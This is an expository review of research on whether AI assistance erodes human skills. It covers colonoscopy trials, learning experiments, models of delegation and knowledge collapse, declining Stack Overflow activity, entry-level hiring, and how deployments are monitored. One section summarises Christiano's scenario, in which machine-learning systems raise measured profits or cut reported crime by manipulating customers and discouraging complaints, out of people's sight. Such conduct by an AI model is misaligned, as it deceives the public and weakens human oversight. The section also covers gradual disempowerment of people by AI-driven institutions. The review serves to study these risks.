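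*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling using λₜ (lambda), which is a person's unaided performance at time t after repeated AI help minus the unaided performance the same person would have reached by then with no AI help. A negative λₜ means the person has been deskilled. Researchers can't observe the second quantity, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group or from the person's earlier record, which is a good guide only if nothing else has changed.

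### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without.

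Four Polish centres introduced one of these tools in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

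| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The six-point fall in the detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed it. The other differences in the table could easily be due to chance. In particular, there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the advanced adenomas, which matter most.

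But Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would be expected if some of those high rates were due to luck.

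With the tool on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before it was introduced. Simple masking doesn't explain this, because the tool didn't keep the detection rate up. Either the patients were different or the doctors were searching less carefully both with and without the tool.

The fall also seems too fast for a loss of skill. Detection dropped by about a fifth in three months. If skill eroded like capability in the stock model, its average life would have to be about a year even if the doctors had stopped practising altogether, and they were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided. A skill built up over 28 years is unlikely to disappear so fast, but attention can lapse in weeks. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI marked growths for them.

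In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues don't think this shift is harmful in itself. In reply to them and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for better trials.

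If the fall is real, the trials that made AI look useful exaggerated its benefit, because they compared days with AI to days without it, on which doctors had become less careful.

### Japan and Norway

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed results from January 2021 to December 2023 for 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI. Doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and stayed about the same among the others.

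Three years is a much better test of slow skill loss than three months, but it also gives doctors time to improve for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suspect that the tool draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones, which could raise the detection rate while patients fared worse. The hospital's researchers replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the tool to make much difference. They attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. Neither side has the follow-up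 data on later cancers that would settle the question.

The closest thing to a withdrawal test comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

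| Phase | Seven less experienced doctors | Six experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is outside that range, but the range still allows a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a large lasting loss, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

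Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on it, since it didn't help them. The less experienced group were still learning, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

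*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies only the Polish study as direct evidence about lost skill and omits the two studies that found no decline. Together, the three studies make a temporary lapse in attention seem more likely than a lasting loss of skill.

### Cancer specialists who felt their judgement fading

Radiation oncology teams plan how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing surrounding organs. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had just adopted an AI tool for drafting these plans. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as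 they worked.

The tool was a success by the usual measures. Planning was 15% faster, the plans improved, and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, some began saying they were accepting doses they couldn't explain. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

These remarks describe at least two problems. Someone who approves plans too quickly may still be able to judge them well, and could start doing so again tomorrow, but someone who has lost the intuition for it can't. Self-reports can't separate the two, and people often overestimate or underestimate their own skill. The researchers also changed the tool partway through the year, adding a display of which colleagues had made earlier decisions and why, which makes the effects of continued use harder to isolate. Asking participants to draw up a few plans without AI at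 the start and end of the year, and having independent experts score them blind, would have shown more about skill than further interviews. The interviews are still useful as a warning, because measures of speed and plan quality would not have revealed either problem.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the field evidence similarly. People are often more capable when working with AI, but the claim that using it makes them less capable when they work alone rests on one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. Research on earlier technologies mostly counts against this claim.

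### Experiments on learning with AI

Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence, though mostly about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The largest difference was on debugging (working out why code fails). The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could be chance, so they learned less without clearly saving time.

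Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Everyone worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on answering correctly.

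| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Effect size (standard deviations) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so more weak students remained in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before the AI appeared, so its 6-point gap is a better estimate for fractions than the first experiment's 17-point gap. The difference in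 skipping was no longer statistically significant in the second experiment.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This suggests that the harm comes from handing over the whole problem, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated.

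The participants could not have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems and the AI group mostly hadn't, which may be enough to explain the gap in solve rates. The skipping suggests that some people also stopped trying. Nobody retested them the next day, so the effect may have lasted anywhere from minutes to years.

Liu and colleagues cite two longer studies. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time afterwards.

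Newer work also suggests that skill depends on thinking for oneself. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant that cost more or less to consult. They used it more when it cost less, and those who used it did worse once it was gone. But a statistical model linked skill more closely to how much reasoning people had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts practise an elite skill differently, as one would expect if they were practising with AI, but the data can't establish that AI caused the change.

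AI can also teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching kidney wounds while AI displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. They continued to outperform a control group in three tests without the guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. The trainee surgeons still made every stitch themselves, whereas someone who asks AI for the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't practise arithmetic.

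### A model of skill and reliance

A quarter of an hour is too short to reveal whether reliance feeds on itself. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this possibility with two quantities that change together. Skill, θ (theta), runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks a person hands to AI. Writing A for the AI's own skill, the equations are

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

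dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what the person learns from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn more when they have more left to learn. The term Δpθ is what they forget through disuse, where Δ (delta) sets the speed of forgetting. The second equation compares the average error of the person's own work, (1 − θ)², with the AI's, (1 − A)². If the AI does better, the person delegates more, at a speed set by κ (kappa). The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

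If people always delegated the same share p, their skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), and there would be no tipping point. If they instead adjust the share to recent results, there are two stable outcomes. They either become fully skilled and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill. The second happens when their starting share is above a threshold. This threshold rises with initial skill, so an expert can start by delegating more than a novice without losing their skill. For someone as skilled as the AI, the threshold is p = (1 − A)/(1 − A + ΔA).

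The paper's default settings are A = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2. The table shows three people who all start with a skill of 0.4. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Time | Skill without AI | Skill, starting at 20% delegated | Share delegated | Skill, starting at 30% delegated | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.35 | 65% |
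| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | Over 99% |

The person who starts at 20% delegation overtakes the AI around time 2 and gradually stops using it. The one who starts at 30% improves a little at first, but delegates more and more because the AI is still better, and by time 5 has less skill than at the start. With delegation fixed at 30%, the same person's skill would have risen to 0.54. The collapse comes entirely from the feedback between skill and delegation, much as the tipping threshold in the capability trap comes from how managers respond to a shortfall.

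At the start, AI cuts this person's average error from 0.36 to 0.33. The advantage over someone practising without AI is gone by about time 0.26, which Huang and Vishnoi call the crossing time. But an employer who saw only the finished work would never see it get worse than it was at the start of AI use. The error stays below 0.33 and ends near 0.25, the AI's own level, because by then the AI is doing everything. In this model, the delayed failure happens only when the AI is taken away. If the AI went down at time 10, the error would jump to 0.79, more than twice what it was before the person had ever used AI.

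A better AI makes the apparent gain last longer because someone practising alone takes longer to catch up with it. From a skill of 0.4, catching up takes 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 units if it is 0.8, and 10.9 units if it is 0.9. The AI user falls behind by then at the latest, because both the AI's work and the user's own less practised work are now worse than the work of someone who kept practising. A better AI also lowers the share of tasks a person can delegate before their skill declines. With an AI skill of 0.8, even a person who matches the AI starts to decline if they delegate more than 11% of tasks, so the person who safely started at 20% would now lose the skill.

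Huang and Vishnoi have not calibrated the model to real people. Their one worked example of calibration uses invented data. They do describe findings that would count against the model, such as early reliance having no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

The bleak result also comes partly from the simplifying assumptions that forgotten skill falls to zero and that people learn nothing from tasks they delegate. In a variant where people learn from the AI's answers as fast as they forget, the low outcome rises to half of the AI's skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a different model, in which more AI help always lowers long-run skill but does not always lower output. Output falls if the loss of skill outweighs the direct help from AI and skills fade quickly enough.

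The model's most questionable assumption is that, with enough practice, people who never use AI always reach a skill of 1, which no AI in the model exceeds. This assumption guarantees that practice wins in the end, but it is already doubtful in some fields.

### When losing a skill costs little

Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of hard cases correctly, while doctors working alone diagnose 40%. It would then be hard to argue that doctors should keep diagnosing unaided for the sake of quality. Their skill might have become as unnecessary as filing brackets by hand in a workshop that owns a grinding machine.

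Some arithmetic supports this view. If the AI works on 99 days out of 100, and relying on it lowers doctors' unaided accuracy from 40% to 30%, the lost skill lowers average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the AI raises it by almost 40. A hospital would be foolish to give up the AI to protect the skill. It might do better to spend money meant for protecting the skill on a second, independent AI system.

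However, an average is a poor guide to the effects of an outage, because an outage affects every patient that day at once. The consequences depend on whether the work can wait. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is running again, but an emergency department has to treat whoever comes in. Emergency staff therefore need enough skill to keep patients safe for a few hours without the AI, though they don't need to match its performance.

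Checking the AI's work takes skill every day. If an AI gets 20% of cases wrong and a doctor corrects a quarter of those errors, the doctor raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the doctor's ability to spot errors then halves, accuracy is 2.5 percentage points lower every working day, which is 25 times the average loss from the outages. This is the best argument for worrying about deskilling even when AI is much better than people.

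A doctor's review of the AI's answers only works if the doctor can tell a wrong answer from a right one. A doctor who overruled more than about 6% of the correct answers would do more harm than good, and someone who solves only 40% of such cases alone may well overrule that many. Where the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, reconsidering every diagnosis from scratch is probably a bad check. A person can more realistically notice that a scan belongs to another patient, or that a recommended dose is ten times the usual one. These checks need some knowledge of the work, but much less than doing it. Programming may be different, because developers often check code by debugging it, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind in debugging.

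Unusual cases are harder to plan for. When people decide which cases to leave to AI, how closely a case resembles those the AI was tested on is a better guide than how difficult it is for a person, because a case that is difficult for a doctor may not be difficult for AI. A patient whose records are missing, or who can't describe the symptoms, may be a simple case for a doctor and still be unlike anything in the test.

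Van de Sande and colleagues argue that people must keep the skills needed when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". By that standard, a radiation oncologist loses little if they can no longer draft a plan as fast as the software, but they still need to be able to judge the plans they approve. That skill protects patients from mistakes in radiation treatment, which can't be undone.

How much a lapse matters also depends on how quickly people recover. If the Norwegian results are typical, an experienced endoscopist who stops using AI soon performs about as well as before. Recovery of this kind isn't possible for a programmer who has delegated every bug to AI since the first day of training, because there is no earlier skill to recover.

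## Shared knowledge and the training of new experts

A hospital can pay for the practice its doctors need to stay skilled, because it employs them. It has much less reason to pay for resources that every hospital uses, such as published medical research or the national supply of young specialists. Software companies likewise depend on answers that programmers have posted online for free. If AI erodes a shared resource like these, all its users share the loss, so no single user has much reason to measure the decline or pay to stop it.

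### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which every decision needs both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and how it affects a particular patient. Treating a patient teaches the doctor mainly about that patient, but it also adds a little to what the profession knows.

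In the paper's software example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system. Posting the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, would help many others but bring the programmer little benefit. If an AI system fixes the bug, the programmer no longer has the main reason to track it down, and so has no solution to post.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. In slightly simplified notation, a person's specific knowledge is

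Y = Y₀ + ae + A

where Y₀ is what the person knows at the start, e is effort, a is how much they learn from it, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. General knowledge, X, passes from one cohort of people to the next:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cE) + d

Here E is the whole community's effort, c is how much that effort adds, and d is how fast the world changes, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

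People put in more effort when they have plenty of general knowledge to apply, and less when AI already gives good advice about their case. The long-run result depends on how strongly they respond to a smaller reward for effort. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, better AI lowers general knowledge without eliminating it. If the same fall reduces effort by more than 4%, there is a threshold below which general knowledge is too poor to make effort worthwhile, and it then shrinks with each cohort until nothing useful remains. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, this collapse happens however much the community knew at the start.

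The table shows long-run results for one set of illustrative values: a 5% response, 100 people, Y₀ = 1, a = 4, c = 1 and d = 0.25. A decision succeeds only if the person gets both parts right.

| AI accuracy (A) | Effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Specific part right | Both right | Both right, minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92% | 76% | 70% | 65 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 88% | 79% | 69% | 68 |
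| 0.7 | 11 | 79% | 81% | 64% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 72% | 82% | 59% | 59 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 0 |

People are best off when AI advice has an accuracy of about 0.4, mainly because they save effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, welfare peaks at a limited level of accuracy, and they suggest that regulators might cap the accuracy of AI advice at that level.

The damage takes time to appear. If this community suddenly gets AI with an accuracy of 1.0, the first cohort makes the right decision 78% of the time, up from 70%. The second cohort is right 71% of the time, the third 66% and the sixth 57%, and the figure keeps falling towards zero. Given the knowledge it inherited, each cohort still does better with AI than without it, so no cohort has a reason to stop using it.

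### What the collapse depends on

The paper is purely theoretical, and some of its assumptions are strong. One is that specific advice is worthless to someone who lacks general knowledge. But an AI system that recommends a drug is already applying general medical knowledge, so the patient may benefit even if the doctor has forgotten it.

A response of more than 4% is also large, and the paper doesn't estimate the response for any real profession. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory medical training probably makes doctors' effort less responsive. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, where training is compulsory, AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

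The basic model also assumes that only people produce new general knowledge. This is no longer true in mathematics, where AI systems found faster ways to multiply matrices and then, in 2026, settled several famous open problems. Acemoglu and colleagues address this possibility in an extension on "synthetic data", which adds a steady flow of AI-generated knowledge to the community's own. In that version, general knowledge can't fall to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it.

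Even a small flow of general knowledge from AI changes the outcome in the example above. If the AI with an accuracy of 1.0 also adds a tenth as much general knowledge to each cohort as people added before AI, the community ends up making the right decision 69% of the time instead of never. That is almost the same as before AI, and it takes hardly any human effort. In this example, total collapse requires AI that is very good at applying knowledge but can discover almost none.

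Mathematics is an unusually easy case, though, because a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that where checking is slow or expensive, AI is likely to recycle its own output instead of adding anything new. Finding out whether a drug works, for example, requires giving it to patients and recording what happens. The discoveries of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the model's premise in mathematics, but much weaker evidence in medicine or management.

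Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are all identical. In real communities, older experts spend much of their time teaching and correcting others, much as grandmothers help to raise children who aren't their own. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to teach, so general knowledge would stay above zero. Mathematically, their teaching works like the steady flow of synthetic data. The objection is sound as long as there are older experts, but they were all beginners once, and if AI keeps beginners out of a profession, the teaching only postpones the decline.

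### Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is the clearest real example of a shrinking public source. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 25,566 in December 2024. The paper argues that AI only sped up a decline that had already begun, and cites the site's layoff of 28% of its staff. But the layoffs came in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence of an earlier decline.

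To estimate AI's share of the fall, a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other websites and found a 25% decline within six months. The largest drops were in posts about the most widely used programming languages, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) think such comparisons can mislead. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, they compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice with 90 hobby communities, where AI is a poor substitute. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The estimate is uncertain, but a relative fall of more than 3.4% is unlikely. They also used software to detect AI-written posts, and found too few extra ones to hide a decline as large as others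 had reported.

They then ran the same analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already diverging. For example, posts in communities for casual questions fell by 18% after the release, but they had already been falling at about that rate every year.

A background decline of 18% a year would have cut Stack Overflow's questions by about a third over those 25 months, which is less than half of the actual fall. AI is probably the main reason for the rest. The Reddit results still show that the availability of AI answers isn't enough on its own to stop people asking each other for help.

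The questions have also become harder on average. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to grade the difficulty of a sample of Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI had the most text to learn from.

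A larger share of advanced questions doesn't mean that there are more of them. Even if 54% of all the site's questions had been advanced by December 2024, that would be about 13,800 in the month, compared with about 16,300 in November 2022. The decline may therefore matter even though the old answers are still online and few people need another explanation of how a loop works.

The people who answer questions are leaving too. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that habitual answerers posted far fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. Among people who mainly asked questions, 4,506 stopped answering other people's questions and only 611 started. The average number of answers per person in this group rose at first, probably because the least active had dropped out.

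The evidence on Wikipedia is more limited. A 2025 study led by Liang Lyu, with Acemoglu and Ozdaglar as coauthors, found that people read and edited articles less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on editing as bounded.

None of this has yet made AI worse at programming, although early language models relied heavily on Stack Overflow for training. Problems could appear first with new software that nobody has discussed in public. AI companies have other sources, such as their users' conversations and the results of running code. If these are enough, the knowledge would survive, but a few companies would own what used to be free to everyone.

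### Fewer first jobs

The supply of experts depends on employers hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, track employment using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers at a time. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap comes from reduced hiring, since employers aren't pushing young workers out of exposed jobs any faster than before.

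Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other possible causes.

| Allowing for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9% |
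| All three | −8% (could be chance) |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation, since the jobs they affect most, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. However, the measure of how sensitive jobs are to rates comes from earlier rate rises and may not work well for office jobs.

Over-hiring explains part of the swing. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by 30 points. But it was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and most of the later fall took it below that level. Leaving out technology companies makes little difference.

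The effects of education are harder to separate from those of AI. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have hurt graduates, or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge they bring to a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −18% and −9% as the ends of a range.

Two other results are reasons for caution. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists accounted for changes in each company's total employment and found a significant decline only from 2024, so something other than AI probably caused part of the earlier fall. Between 2022 and 2024, national survey data also showed a gap of only about 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll sample.

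The best evidence for AI's role is that the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment has held steady or grown. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet say by how much.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers found the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3–8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy it barely changed. The researchers name interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as possible causes besides AI.

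The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the starting point. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* projects growth from 2015–19 instead and estimates a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the overall mix of occupations stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That doesn't rule out a problem for beginners, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

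The effect on expertise would appear much later. Suppose an engineer takes ten years to become senior and then works for another twenty. If companies hire a fifth fewer beginners from now on, the number of senior engineers stays the same for ten years and then falls by about 1% a year for the next twenty. The companies save on beginners' wages from the first month. A company that trains beginners may lose them to a competitor, so each has a reason to leave the training to others.

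Whether the fall would do any harm is uncertain. Companies may need fewer senior engineers by then, or AI may help people learn faster.

Enrolment in computing degrees at American universities fell in autumn 2026, and Han and colleagues link students' changing interest in the subject to generative AI. Students who chose another degree that autumn would have graduated in about 2030, so the drop has not yet reduced the workforce. The drop could be a sensible reaction to a weak job market, or could leave too few programmers if hiring recovers.

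### Code that nobody on the team wrote

A software team's understanding of its code is also shared, because no single programmer knows all of a large system. If AI writes most of the code, the team may release features faster for years while fewer and fewer of its members can repair the system without AI. Nobody seems to have followed teams long enough to find out. The closest evidence is Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging, which came from a single short session.

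A useful study would compare code of the same age and difficulty, some written by people and some by AI. The researchers would introduce the same kinds of fault into both and time the repairs, with and without AI. If the AI-written code took longer to repair only when people worked without AI, the lost understanding would matter mainly when AI was unavailable. If it took longer even with AI, the team would have a more serious problem, which no one could have seen from its record of new features.

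### Institutions that decay behind good numbers

The AI researcher Paul Christiano extends this worry to society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure, such as raising profits or lowering reported crime. Christiano expects it to improve real outcomes at first. Later, the easiest way to raise profits may be to manipulate customers, and the easiest way to lower reported crime may be to discourage complaints. By then people may find it hard to notice or correct the problem, because they depend on the same machine learning systems for information.

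In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might let this happen. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, the institutions can prosper while neglecting the public. Competition pushes each institution to replace people whenever AI is cheaper, so this can happen without any AI system seizing power.

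One reply is that people would have their own AI advisers, which could warn them that an institution was failing and help them to organise. That would be useful if the advisers were trustworthy and people could still vote officials out or take their money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues worry that those powers would weaken too.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that the problem would remain even if AI carried out every task perfectly. For example, a public agency might send an applicant a correct decision based on a rule that nobody the applicant can reach is able to explain. Yao accepts that many skills can disappear harmlessly, but thinks people still need enough understanding to choose goals and challenge decisions. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

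Christiano's scenario is mostly an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, because profits and crime figures could look good indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism is easier to test, because governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Many of these governments are unresponsive to the public. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so losing that dependence doesn't always make an accountable government unresponsive.

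## Monitoring AI deployments over years

It is hard to measure whether AI is making a whole government less responsive. A hospital or software company can more easily measure how AI affects its staff, because it can test them, but few seem to do so. Most monitoring checks whether the AI still works, and an AI can work perfectly while the people around it lose the ability to correct or replace it.

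### What organisations monitor now

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for NIST, the American standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government staff and about 200 outside experts. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. For hospitals, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests measures such as factual errors in a sample of the AI's output, how often staff accept its drafts and how heavily they edit them.

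Suppose a hospital tracks the usual measures while its doctors slowly lose the ability to work without AI. This is what it would probably see:

| Measure | Probable change as doctors' skill declines |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | None, because the test doesn't involve doctors |
| Drift (changes in the AI's data or performance) | None |
| Incident reports | Perhaps fewer at first, because doctors notice fewer mistakes |
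| Usage | A rise, which looks like successful adoption |
| User ratings | None, or a rise |
| Edits to the AI's drafts | A fall, as if the AI had improved |

Edit rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of its drafts and staff correct 80% of those mistakes, so they edit 8% of drafts. A year later they edit only 5%. The AI may have improved, with mistakes in 6.25% of drafts and staff still correcting 80% of them. Or the AI may be no better, and staff now correct only half of its mistakes. Mistakes would remain in 1.25% of the finished documents in the first case and 5% in the second. To find out which happened, someone has to recheck a sample of the drafts that staff accepted unchanged.

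People who work on monitoring know about this gap. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how to document "how users change behavior based on using these systems". Human interaction took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, so researchers may have neglected it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that this kind of audit has no good benchmarks and no clear starting point.

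Organisations also find it burdensome to track anything for years because it takes extra logging and a long wait. NIST (2026) lists the right frequency of monitoring as an open question. Based on the stock model, part of the answer may be to monitor more often when the support can decline faster. A yearly check may be enough for the supply of trained specialists, but it would miss a lot of lapses in attention, which can happen within weeks.

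### What the rules require

The main legal duty to monitor deployed AI systems in Europe comes from Article 72 of the EU AI Act. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A provider must write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

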